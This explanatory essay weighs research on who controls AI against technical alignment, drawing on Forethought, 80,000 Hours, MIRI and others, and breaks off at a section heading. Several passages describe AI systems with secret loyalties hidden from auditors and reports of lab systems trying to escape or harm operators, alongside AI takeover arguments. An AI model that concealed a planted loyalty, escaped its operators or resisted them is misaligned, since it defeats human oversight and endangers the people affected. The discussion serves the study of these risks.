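# Is research on who controls AI neglected compared with technical alignment?

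## What is being compared, and the terms of the dispute

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns the behaviour of machines. Its best-known branch, technical alignment, seeks ways to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. A less familiar line of research studies who sets those goals, what entitles them to that power, who can question them and how they could be removed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for the most advanced systems, opens with the complaint that the debate has focused on the machine. Some people who study AI risk call this imbalance a mistake, while others defend it on the grounds that technical work should come first.

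An invented case shows that solving technical alignment would not solve the problem of who controls AI. A businessman owns an AI system that runs the ports, payments and power grid of a small country. Engineers have tested the system for years and found no fault. It carries out his instructions as he means them and conceals nothing from him. He holds all the voting shares in the company, no law requires him to explain his orders, and no court or minister can dismiss him. One winter he tells the system to cut the electricity to a town whose council has criticised him, and it does so within the hour.

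By the usual engineering standard, the system worked. The failure lies with its owner, whom nobody could question beforehand or remove afterwards. Suppose instead that an elected board owns the same system, publishes its orders and answers to a court, but the system has acquired a goal nobody gave it and cuts off the town's electricity against the board's instructions. Voters can remove the board, but that won't restore the electricity. Better testing might have prevented this failure, but it would not have stopped the businessman.

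*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. Alignment concerns whether a model will behave well, accountability concerns what happens when it does not, and either can exist without the other. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group of people at the expense of others. He would call such a system misaligned, because he thinks alignment depends partly on the interests of the people a system affects. The businessman's system is aligned in the narrower sense that it obeys its owner's intentions.

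Actual failures may mix the two kinds. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for people choosing a career, warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties, meaning that they would serve one person or small group while appearing to serve their stated purpose. An army that bought such a system would find it disobedient, though the system would be obeying the executive who planted the loyalty. Obedience can also make an unchecked owner more dangerous. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want to seize power may hesitate to rely on an AI system that could turn on them, and that successful alignment would remove that reason to hesitate.

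### Alignment, governance and the study of controllers

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) divides alignment into a normative problem (which values an AI system should have) and a technical problem (how to make the system act on them). Technical alignment is work on the second problem. In a common method, people or other AI models judge a system's outputs against a list of specifications, and developers adjust the system so that its outputs fit the list more closely. The paper describes the results of such feedback methods as mixed. Other technical alignment researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, or test how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

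Developers typically write the list of specifications themselves. An engineer can spend a career making systems fit the list better without asking who had the authority to write it or who could force a change. Those questions are about the controllers, the people and bodies that can decide how a powerful AI system is built, used and restricted. Controllers include the executives, boards and investors of frontier developers (the companies and public bodies that build the most capable AI systems of their time), as well as officials and heads of state.

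AI governance research is much broader than the study of who controls AI, covering rules, institutions and policy for AI of every sort. *Navigating Governance Paradigms* (2024) describes the field's early task as establishing global norms, policies and institutions for advanced AI. The list in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) includes technical standards, third-party certification, permits, competition law, ethics oversight boards and "compute governance", which means tracking and controlling the high-end chips that AI depends on. Some of the field is engineering. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses "technical AI governance" to mean analysis and tools that help policymakers see where to intervene, compare their options and enforce their decisions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda from the Technical Governance Team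 at the research institute MIRI, catalogues about 400 research questions, both technical and institutional.

Research on controllers is a small part of this field. It examines who holds power over AI, by what right and under what checks, and how others can remove them. 80,000 Hours gives several examples of practical work: designing contracts between AI companies and governments so that no single party gains too much influence, protecting whistleblowers so that executives cannot suppress staff concerns, and giving legislatures and auditors access to the best systems when wider release would be unsafe. *Who Can Say No?* similarly examines who controls the pace of AI development, given that leading developers have publicly admitted that AI is advancing too quickly and each claims to be unable to slow down unless the others do.

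Much of the dispute over neglect comes from confusing research on controllers with AI governance research as a whole. Designing a method for tracking chips across borders is AI governance research, but research on controllers asks narrower questions, such as which official may order the seizure of those chips and who could overrule that official. A critic who says that hardly anyone works on controllers and a funder who replies that governance institutes have multiplied may both be right. Conversely, even if very few people work on controllers, that does not show that AI governance in general is understaffed.

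Research on who controls AI also overlaps with technical alignment. Auditors who search a model for secret loyalties use alignment researchers' methods, and their findings constrain whoever controls the model. 80,000 Hours counts such audits as a remedy for both dangers because they make it harder for either humans or AI systems to tamper with a system's objectives. Anyone comparing spending on the two fields has to decide where to count this work, and the choice could considerably change the total for research on who controls AI, because that field is so small.

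### Legitimacy, accountability and replaceability

Ordinary speech tends to run together three properties that power can have or lack.

Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over others, as distinct from the ability to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a widely held view that a state can be an effective authority, meaning that people obey it, without having a right to rule. If two neighbours ask a third to settle a quarrel over a fence and agree beforehand to accept her ruling, they give her legitimacy. She owes nobody an explanation, and under their agreement neither of them can dismiss her.

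Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, adds that transparency alone is not enough, because a person can publish information without having to answer to any particular body. A man who cheated his sisters out of the family bakery must still show the tax inspector his books, answer questions about them and pay a fine if the figures are wrong. He is accountable for his taxes, even though he has no right to the bakery and the inspector cannot remove him from it.

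Replaceability means being able, in practice, to remove power holders against their will, by a known procedure and without violence. According to Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats*, the philosopher Karl Popper defined democracy this way, as a means to remove those in power without bloodshed. A power holder can be replaceable without being legitimate or accountable. For example, the members of a gardening society may be able to vote out their chairman every spring, even though he took office through a miscounted ballot and the rules never oblige him to say what he does with the fees.

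The businessman with the power grid is plainly neither accountable nor replaceable. His legitimacy is harder to judge. He may have bought every share honestly, but owning the company may not give him any right over the town's electricity.

### What funders mean by neglect

Charitable funders use "neglected" in a fairly specific sense. *Cause Selection*, a statement of method by the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), sets out three criteria for choosing a field. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Tractability is the prospect that a funder could contribute to significant progress. Neglectedness is whether parts of a problem receive little support "relative to their importance".

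80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these criteria into a calculation. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and it defines the terms so that they multiply to give the quantity a donor wants to know:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

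The three factors on the right are scale, solvability and neglectedness. An extra dollar is a larger percentage increase when the present budget is smaller, so a field with little funding scores high on neglectedness. Counting neglectedness in a field's favor assumes diminishing returns, meaning that people take the best opportunities first and later money achieves less.

Extra money does not always do more good where less is being spent. Suppose that cleaning a river and cleaning a lake would do equal good, and that donors spend $10 million a year on the river and $1 million on the lake. Doubling the river budget would clear 1 per cent of its pollution, while doubling the lake budget would clear 0.1 per cent. An extra dollar then does the same good in either place, because the lake is harder to clean and this offsets the advantage of its smaller budget.

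For this reason 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which it says causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. Only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent ageing directly, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve. Research on who controls AI could be in a similar position. Funders may have overlooked it, or they may have considered it and doubted that research would restrain a head of state.

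The comparison also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as malaria does beside global health. The same difficulty arises in its own profile of power concentration, a state in which a small group makes the important decisions without effective checks. The profile, which has funding figures from September 2025, counts a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration, but acknowledges that a great many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work on power concentration generally. A constitutional lawyer who has never written about AI may still have produced an argument that a court later uses against an AI company. 80,000 Hours calls such contributions indirect effort. It usually leaves them out of the neglectedness score and accounts for them under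 solvability, reasoning that extra direct spending will achieve less where others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

Scale and neglectedness must also be measured for the same problem. If an advocate compares the harm from every kind of unchecked power with the budget for AI-specific work alone, the ratio will be large but mean very little.

A small budget still matters, because early work in a nearly empty field can reveal that a problem is easier than people supposed. 80,000 Hours says so few people have worked on AI-enabled power concentration that nobody yet knows what works. That is a fair argument for funding some exploration, but a much weaker one for moving a large share of the money away from alignment. The kind of neglectedness that could justify such a move is a shortage of money and labour relative to a problem's importance and to what more effort could achieve.

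### The positions and the facts that divide them

One view is that funders should spend more on research into who controls AI, because obedient AI could give a few people power that nobody can check. A second view puts technical alignment first, because even a legitimate and accountable controller cannot safely use a system that does not obey. The third view is that alignment presupposes legitimate authority, because "align AI with human intentions" is an incomplete instruction until someone has settled whose intentions count and why.

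Few writers fit one of these positions exactly. 80,000 Hours places power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but ranks takeover by AI systems above it. For now, it advises most people to keep the risk of concentration in mind rather than work on it directly. LaCroix comes closest to the view that alignment presupposes legitimate authority. He holds that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance and that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats a harsher charge from the critics Gebru and Torres, that the technical focus of alignment, together with talk of human survival, helps developers evade accountability. Even if the charge is true, it does not show that alignment research is unnecessary, because a system that resists its operators is dangerous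 no matter who profits from the warning.

Comparing budgets cannot settle the claim that alignment presupposes legitimate authority, because the claim is partly about what alignment means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* observes that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. If the term includes the choice of whose intentions count, research on who controls AI is a branch of alignment, and comparing the two makes little sense. The narrow definition, which excludes that choice, keeps the comparison possible, but it also means calling the businessman's system aligned.

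The rest of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact:

1. How much money and labour go to technical alignment, to AI governance research and to research on controllers?
2. Which is the greater danger, AI takeover or human takeover? AI takeover means that AI systems acting against human intentions seize lasting control. Human takeover means that one person or a small group does so using AI that obeys them.
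3. Do the existing checks on controllers work? If boards, courts, regulators and elections can already restrain or remove the people who run AI, new research has less to add.
4. Would more research produce better checks? 80,000 Hours concedes that power-seeking people in positions of authority might simply remove safeguards that had become inconvenient.

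## The case for more research on who controls AI

People who want more research on who controls AI usually start with rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through every society, including dictatorships, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has always been a crucial check on leaders. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials might remove that check.

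David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led an alignment testing team at the AI company Anthropic, extends the point to ordinary citizens. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. States that schooled their people and shared power with them, he argued, fought better and produced more than their rivals. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his account, people the state doesn't need as workers or soldiers can still protest, but a government facing millions of unemployed protesters has a reason to restrict protest.

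However, some of the more than 200 successful coups that Forethought counts between 1950 and 2010 needed very few people. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson used Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how this is possible in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. Few soldiers want to fight their own countrymen or end up on the losing side, so the plotters' main task is to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the new leader. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it starts to look true. A tenth of an army can win this way even when most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers never find out that they are the majority.

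Seizing power has never required much active cooperation, though governing afterwards takes more. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent had spread through society. Refusal to cooperate is also a much stronger check in some countries than in others. Mature democracies almost never have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. An army of obedient machines would therefore add most to the danger where human refusal now works best, and less in a country where 60 soldiers can depose a president.

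An elected leader can also dismantle the checks on his power one by one, which political scientists call an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century to an authoritarian state by 2020 without the help of AI. But a leader on this path has to hold a coalition together and give its members justifications they can accept. If AI systems did the coalition's work, he would no longer need to persuade them.

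### Three ways to do without other people

Forethought's April 2025 report is about AI systems that can operate robots and outperform the best human experts at tasks useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. No such systems existed at the time. The report describes three developments that would let a small group use them against a state.

One risk is an AI workforce openly loyal to the head of an institution. Leaders have to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, whereas developers could train AI systems to put one person's orders above everything else. Forethought does not expect this by default, since legislators and the press would push for government and military systems that obey the law. But leaders already have the authority to ask for obedience. A president could point out that he is commander-in-chief, that weapons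 have always done what their operators told them, and that a rival country is arming quickly. Designers would also have to deal with conflicts between law, orders and ethics, and somebody has to decide what a system should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. A system trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for choosing between them, might carry out an illegal order.

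Davidson told AXRP that an army of robots answering only to the president might be lawful in the United States, although it would defeat the evident purpose of the Constitution, which was written by people who never imagined such an army. He thinks this route could succeed without the other two, because the uses of an obedient army are obvious and the leader would not need a brilliant strategy. Not every robot would have to be loyal. If 10 per cent obeyed the leader and the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent could decide the outcome.

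A head of state can demand loyalty openly, but an AI company executive has no legal authority over the army and would need AI systems that are secretly loyal. Forethought worries that if AI systems one day replace most of a company's engineers, an executive could have a hidden loyalty built into the company's systems without any other human knowing. Those systems could then pass it on to their successors, including the ones that armies eventually buy. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, but in April 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and creating it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

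Davidson gives several reasons why a company might never manage it. An investigator might run a new test on an old copy of a model years later and expose the plan. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of a single model, and they already watch for foreign tampering. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, also suggested that a company able to build a convincing double agent might be deterred by doubts about whether the agent was loyal to the company itself. Davidson doubted that this would stop a company that trusted its own tests, but he agreed that executives who fear misalignment would hesitate to deploy their systems in the army quickly.

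Forethought's remaining concern is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to resist. But Forethought expects access to narrow to fewer developers, and to fewer people within each one. Rising costs could force most companies to stop competing, a company whose AI can do AI research could pull far ahead, or a government could merge the leading companies into a national project. Within a developer, dangerous capabilities would justify tighter restrictions on staff access, but executives and senior officials might be able to exempt themselves.

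Davidson knows of no case in which an arms manufacturer used its products to overthrow the government that was buying them. The government's own soldiers operate the weapons, and several rival firms supply them, so the firms would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI developer would not need to conspire with rivals. Davidson is less confident that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI systems in the army or government. He thinks a plotter would most likely use that access to get advice on how to install them. Without them, the plotter would need AI that could invent and build a new military force almost unaided, which Davidson concedes is closer to science fiction.

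### Routes without a coup

Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration, which adds two slower routes. Neither requires anyone to storm a building.

The first is economic. Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because productive workers pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, governments would have more reason to look after those companies. Elections might continue but matter less. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by natural resources to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is evidence that accountability would weaken, but not that it would disappear. Norway, for example, was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

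80,000 Hours also considers whether one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and the owner of AI that replaced this labour might collect a similar share. But according to the profile's notes, such an actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept the risk that one of its factions might later copy the strategy. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6 per cent. The related possibility that the leader in AI might claim the resources of outer space before anyone else could reach them is even more speculative.

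The other slow route is interference with public understanding. Most people would lose from extreme concentration of power and would have reason to resist it if they saw it coming. But companies and governments might keep their best systems secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without those systems to follow. AI advisers might also be biased towards the companies that built them, and careless training could cause this even if nobody intended it. Powerful groups could also run persuasion campaigns aimed at individual legislators. 80,000 Hours imagines a national AI council that gets its security, data and advice from one company's systems. The company's executives could seize control but never need to, because each risk assessment is already slightly biased in their favour.

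Hadshar calls this the least studied part of the argument and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration on its own. Davidson's evidence for AI's persuasiveness is also thin. He cited from memory an experiment in which AI-written posts on Reddit ranked near the top for persuasiveness when compared with those of human commenters. Filan added that the researchers were unlikely to publish it because they had broken the forum's rules. Davidson expected AI to become skilled at long-range political strategy later, since that skill is harder to train.

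### Why the result might last

Past dictatorships have ended through strikes, uprisings, defeats in war and succession struggles. 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could protect a regime from all of these. Strikes would not threaten a ruler who did not need workers, and an uprising would have little chance against an automated army. AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. If one power dominated the whole world, no foreign enemy could defeat it. Forethought adds that the ruler would no longer have to keep his allies satisfied, because AI systems could replace them too.

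These reasons apply only if automation is nearly complete, because a ruler who still needs people to mine copper or repair power lines depends on people who can refuse. Lasting control also requires AI systems that keep doing what their owner wants. Forethought points out that a coup might succeed with systems that only appeared to obey, and that those systems might then seize power from the coup's leader. A brief human takeover could therefore happen whether or not technical alignment succeeds.

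### What the argument assumes

The table lists the different premises that the routes depend on, based on how Forethought and 80,000 Hours describe each route.

| Route | Capability required | Where AI must be in wide use | Large lead by one developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce openly loyal to a leader | Good enough to replace soldiers or officials | Army or government | Not needed |
| Secret loyalties | Good enough to replace them, and to hide a loyalty from auditors | Army or government | Not essential, but makes detection much harder |
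| Exclusive access used alone | Far beyond human experts in weapons, hacking or strategy | Not necessarily anywhere | Needed, unless a few insiders keep the best systems from everyone else |
| Government dependence on AI revenue | Good enough to replace much paid work | The economy | Not needed |
| One actor outgrowing the world | Good enough to replace most paid work | The economy | Needed, and for a long time |
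| Interference with public understanding | Persuasive or widely trusted advice | Public and official life | Helpful but not needed |

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do all this. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would perform every task better and more cheaply than people, but did not reach 50 per cent for the full automation of labour until 2116. AI has improved a great deal since the survey, so both dates may be too late. The gap between them still matters, because most of these routes depend on institutions replacing people, which could happen long after it becomes technically possible.

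A large lead is a separate premise, usually based on the idea that AI able to do AI research would improve itself so quickly that competitors could not catch up. The median respondent in the same survey put the chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI at 20 per cent. Someone who rejects the idea of such rapid self-improvement can still worry about a president with an obedient army. That risk depends on military automation. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30 per cent chance that by 2030 a G20 country would field a lethal weapon that operates with no human in the loop, though fielding one such weapon would fall far short of replacing an army.

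### Whether power would stay dispersed

The main objection is that power may remain dispersed without special effort. Filan asked Davidson why others would not use powerful AI to stop people who use it to do bad things. 80,000 Hours gives other reasons for optimism. AI may turn out to be less capable than its developers hope, or feedback from automated research may be too weak to give anyone a lasting lead. Competition may keep giving the public better models. Legislatures, courts, journalists and voters would also fight to keep the power they have.

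Hadshar grants that all of this is possible and that extreme concentration is far from guaranteed. But she argues that the probability is still high enough to be very concerning, and that AI may advance too fast for institutions to adapt. She does not estimate that probability or show that the forces spreading power are weaker than the forces concentrating it.

Duvenaud doubts that today's powerful groups could defend their position, and cites the English aristocracy as a precedent. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could watch the Industrial Revolution happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. The example seems at odds with his pessimism, since industrialisation eventually spread power more widely. Duvenaud attributes this to the state's need for productive citizens and capable soldiers. If he is right, power would not spread this way in an economy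 that needed neither. But historians also credit ideas, religion and organised protest with the growth of democracy, and the more those mattered, the less a fall in the value of labour would weaken democracy.

Davidson's answer to Filan is stronger because it grants that everyone might have good AI. Even if a president's opponents had a model as capable as his, they could not install it on the army's robots or give it a ministry's legal powers. The objection is therefore a good response to worries about exclusive access and about one actor outgrowing the world, but a much weaker response to worries about a workforce loyal to a leader. A court, a legislature or a procurement office could prevent that if it were willing to refuse him such an army.

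### From the danger to the budget

Davidson told AXRP that he would rank AI-enabled coups second in importance among the risks from advanced AI, behind AI takeover. He ranks coups first once he accounts for neglect, meaning that an additional researcher or dollar would do more good there. He also ranks them above terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he said he had not studied that comparison in depth. Very few people want to kill everyone, and nearly everyone in power has an interest in stopping them, whereas many people want more power and some of them will control the most capable AI by default.

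80,000 Hours uses a formula that can link a problem's importance to the case for funding it. Suppose human takeover were half as important as AI takeover and had a twentieth as many people working on it. An extra researcher would then do ten times as much good working on human takeover, provided that doubling the workforce solved the same share of either problem. If doubling the workforce solved only a tenth as large a share of the human takeover problem, an extra researcher would do equal good on either problem. Davidson's ranking therefore relies on an untested assumption about how much research can achieve.

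A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, responding to Hadshar's profile, rated the risk of people using AI to seize power as equal to or greater than that of AI takeover. They hoped that by 2027 ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it, but expected the first 50 people to have a hard time because much of the basic work of defining the problem remained. Hadshar is more cautious about expanding the field. She warns that publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a scramble in which each side tries to seize it first.

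These endorsements are not independent. Hadshar co-wrote the coup report before she wrote the profile, and Forethought discloses that Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research while working at what is now Coefficient Giving. The endorsements therefore carry less weight than independent ones would, though this is no reason to think the argument is wrong.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that research on preventing AI systems from escaping control is still massively underfunded, and that the wider question of keeping civilisation aligned with human interests is even more underfunded in relative terms. He added that the wider question is much harder to make progress on. It is also less neglected in one sense, because almost everyone already favours better institutions. He thinks the neglected work is designing institutions that use AI and can survive its effects. His view supports new money for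 research on who controls AI, but gives no reason to take that money from alignment.

### An earlier version of the argument

Researchers were arguing that alignment was not enough well before the recent concern about coups. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, rated ten areas of AI research by how much they might help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which teaches a system what its user wants. He gave 7 to computational social choice, which studies ways to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and 8 to accountability in machine learning. He also considered accountability far more neglected, scoring it 7 out of 10 against 1 for preference learning, and expected the gap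 to persist until 2030. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

Critch reasoned that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, while the real world will contain many of both. He compared alignment researchers with earlier AI researchers who focused on making systems more capable and assumed that the systems' place in society could wait. He also thought companies would pay for some safety work anyway. For instance, they need products that keep working in unfamiliar conditions, so he gave research on that problem only 1 out of 10.

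He thought technical research could make it harder for companies to reject regulation as impossible. Suppose the public demands that AI systems be fair, but the necessary methods are ten years away. A company can call the demand unreasonable, and legislators may agree. That excuse is much weaker if computer scientists have already published a working method. He considered this the most important contribution a computer scientist could make to preventing an AI catastrophe.

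Critch's ranking supports research on controllers less directly than it may seem. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model and is a standard part of technical alignment, also scored 8, and much of what he recommended was computer science. He does address controllers in his section on accountability, where he suggests helping company employees and regulators consider whether technology companies should themselves be more accountable. But he was mainly worried about interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and did not single out the risk that a chief executive or president might seize power. Davidson and his colleagues later supplied that part of the argument.

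Filan replied to Critch that accountability is not always an improvement, because an established company can capture its regulator and use the rules to keep out competitors. He wanted researchers to support only the legitimate demands, and to examine how a form of oversight works as well as how many people have a say in it. Critch defended the European Union's data protection law, saying it had started a process in which the public, through governments, could decide what technology companies may do. That answers the objection that the law is imperfect, but it doesn't explain how to tell a good demand from a bad one, which is a question for research on who controls AI.

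The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different doubt. He suggested that if developers learn to align one system with one user, that user could just as well be a company or a government, and AI systems acting for different people could take part in existing markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everyone a stronger agent does not make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. He added that systems would also have to be transparent and visibly fair to the people around them. The two men disagreed less about the value of better institutions than their rankings suggest. Christiano called improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, but he expected most of that work to look nothing like AI research and doubted that computer scientists were best suited to it.

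## The case for keeping technical alignment first

Critch and Christiano were arguing about a world in which developers have learned to make AI systems serve their users. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, think developers are very far from learning this. In their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect that nobody could steer a superintelligence, an AI that would outdo every human at all mental tasks, if it were built with today's methods. If they are right, nobody will control such a system, and research on who controls it addresses a situation that will never arise.

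### A system nobody can steer

Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss the argument in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode. Soares says engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model as it processes data, but they don't understand the finished numbers. He compares them to animal breeders who know how to house and pair animals but cannot read their DNA. The resulting system may have drives nobody intended. Soares argues that almost any drive is easier to satisfy with more resources, so a sufficiently capable system would compete with people for them. It could harm people without hating them, just as builders destroy ants' nests without hating ants.

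He adds that engineers can rely on trial and error only while systems are weak. Once a system is strong enough to seize the world's resources, the first failure leaves no chance to try another idea.

In MIRI's *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* (2023), Soares says that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, rather than in choosing the goal. He expects the first such minds to be messy collections of makeshift parts with no single goal, whose behaviour depends on how they settle their internal conflicts. A superintelligence might eventually settle on one goal, but by then it would not let anyone change it. One of his examples is the "diamond maximiser", an imaginary AI that aims only to make as much diamond as possible. Choosing this goal involves no politics, but the problem of designing an AI to pursue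 it remains. When people suggest training schemes, Soares replies that these might make a system care a little about diamonds in some situations, which falls far short of making it pursue them reliably.

On this view, a dictator who wants AI to serve him and a parliament that wants it to serve the public face the same engineering problem, and both would fail to solve it. Soares told Bateman that everyone shares an interest in "not racing to be the first to lose control". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively soon.

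Yudkowsky and Soares have not established everything this argument needs. A review of their book in Lawfare identifies three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third matters most for research on who controls AI, for a reason Scott Alexander gave in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written the month OpenAI launched. He argued that if AI improves slowly, there will probably be many roughly equal systems that people can adjust until the systems cooperate, and people will then have to worry about who controls them. He thought OpenAI's plan to share its work made most sense in that case, and doubted that it made sense if one system might suddenly leap ahead of all the others.

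Control also comes in degrees. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the more modest aim of influencing AI systems' motives and options enough for people to use the systems' labour. But anyone who can use that labour can also misuse it. A colonel who wants robots to surround a parliament for one night needs them to follow orders that night, whether or not they would still obey him as superintelligences.

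Researchers studying who controls AI therefore have plenty to work on before anyone solves alignment in Soares's sense. They would have more afterwards, because someone plotting to seize power would have one less reason to hold back if they trusted their AI systems. Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, and that this danger exists whether or not a system escapes control.

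### Warning signs in the laboratory

Some laboratory tests support part of this case. Soares told Bateman in September 2025 that AI systems had already tried to escape from the lab, and that some had tried to kill their operators when testers tricked them into thinking they could. He did not want to make too much of this, because the systems might have been playing a role rather than following a plan, and it is hard to tell which when nobody understands what training has produced.

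Such attempts fail for now, so researchers can learn from them. But Soares does not expect people to respond competently to the danger. He said that ten years earlier, people assured him that nobody would let an advanced AI onto the internet, and that it would talk only to trained gatekeepers who checked everything it produced. Instead, developers put their systems on the internet as soon as they could.

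The story of the gatekeepers is as much about the people in charge as about the machines. Managers chose to connect those systems, and a board or regulator with the power to overrule them might have chosen differently. Better alignment would make such a decision less dangerous, but it would not determine who gets to make it.

The tests are evidence that training can produce behaviour its designers did not want. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to seize lasting control, because the systems may only have been playing a role. A system that behaves unreliably can also still be useful to a plotter. Suppose a company asks an AI system to test the company's defences, and the system also breaks into a supplier's computers. That is a failure of alignment, but the system would still be useful to an owner who wanted the break-in.

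### Caution, competition and the race

Another argument for putting alignment first is that talking about who will control AI encourages people to race for it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, has made this argument most carefully. He has since joined Anthropic, as he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, so he has a stake in one of the competitors.

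Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, contrasted two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. In the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from building it too fast or too carelessly, so the priority is to coordinate and slow down. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is which governments, companies or people build it first. The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone focused on competition may want to speed up a favoured country's AI industry, which looks reckless to someone focused on caution.

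Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition for poor reasons. They find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, and they are too confident about which side is good. Speeding up a company or country can also be lucrative. Misaligned AI, by contrast, reminds people of science fiction.

In a later essay, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he applied this to efforts to get American policymakers interested in winning the AI race. He worried that these efforts might produce a national project with little regard for safety, and that other governments would respond with projects of their own. Those governments might even mobilise public money faster than the United States, in which case the efforts would have damaged America's lead.

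The history of the AI companies lends this some support. Bateman recounted on the podcast that Sam Altman said he had to develop OpenAI because he feared Google would build advanced AI and did not trust it with the "dictatorial power" this might bring. Fear that Google would control advanced AI thus helped create another company that might control it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of MIRI noted that many AI executives had written about the benefits of AI long before they were rich, and he declined to guess whether they also wanted to be the ones in control. Whatever their motives, MIRI (2024) concludes that humanity must "stop treating AI as a domain for international rivalry".

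However, people who think in terms of competition want to choose the winner, while research on controllers is about how to restrain whoever wins. Karnofsky's own doubts strengthen the case for restraint. He admits that it is hard to devise a test of who would be a good decision-maker, because people's behaviour today reveals little about what they would do with enormous power. His best suggestion is to put more trust in those who will sacrifice their own lead to avoid a catastrophe. If nobody can tell in advance which rulers will be trustworthy, rules that work even when they aren't become more important.

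Research of this kind might also slow the race. Karnofsky, who puts misalignment first, suggests that two equally matched powers could agree beforehand to share territory and resources, so that neither had to fear losing everything. He says he doesn't know what such agreements would look like or whether anyone could enforce them. He also says he hasn't seen much work on them, so this is a gap in research on who controls AI.

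Even Karnofsky's caution frame includes questions of power. He ranks misaligned AI as the worst outcome and a struggle among well-armed rivals as the next worst, partly because it could leave one person in permanent control of much of the galaxy. He adds in a note that some versions of the struggle could be worse than misaligned AI, for instance if the winners deliberately inflicted suffering. The argument about racing therefore works against people who want to give their favourites a lead. It has some force against anyone who advertises AI as a route to absolute power, and very little against someone drafting rules that would bind every competitor.

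### Who already stands guard

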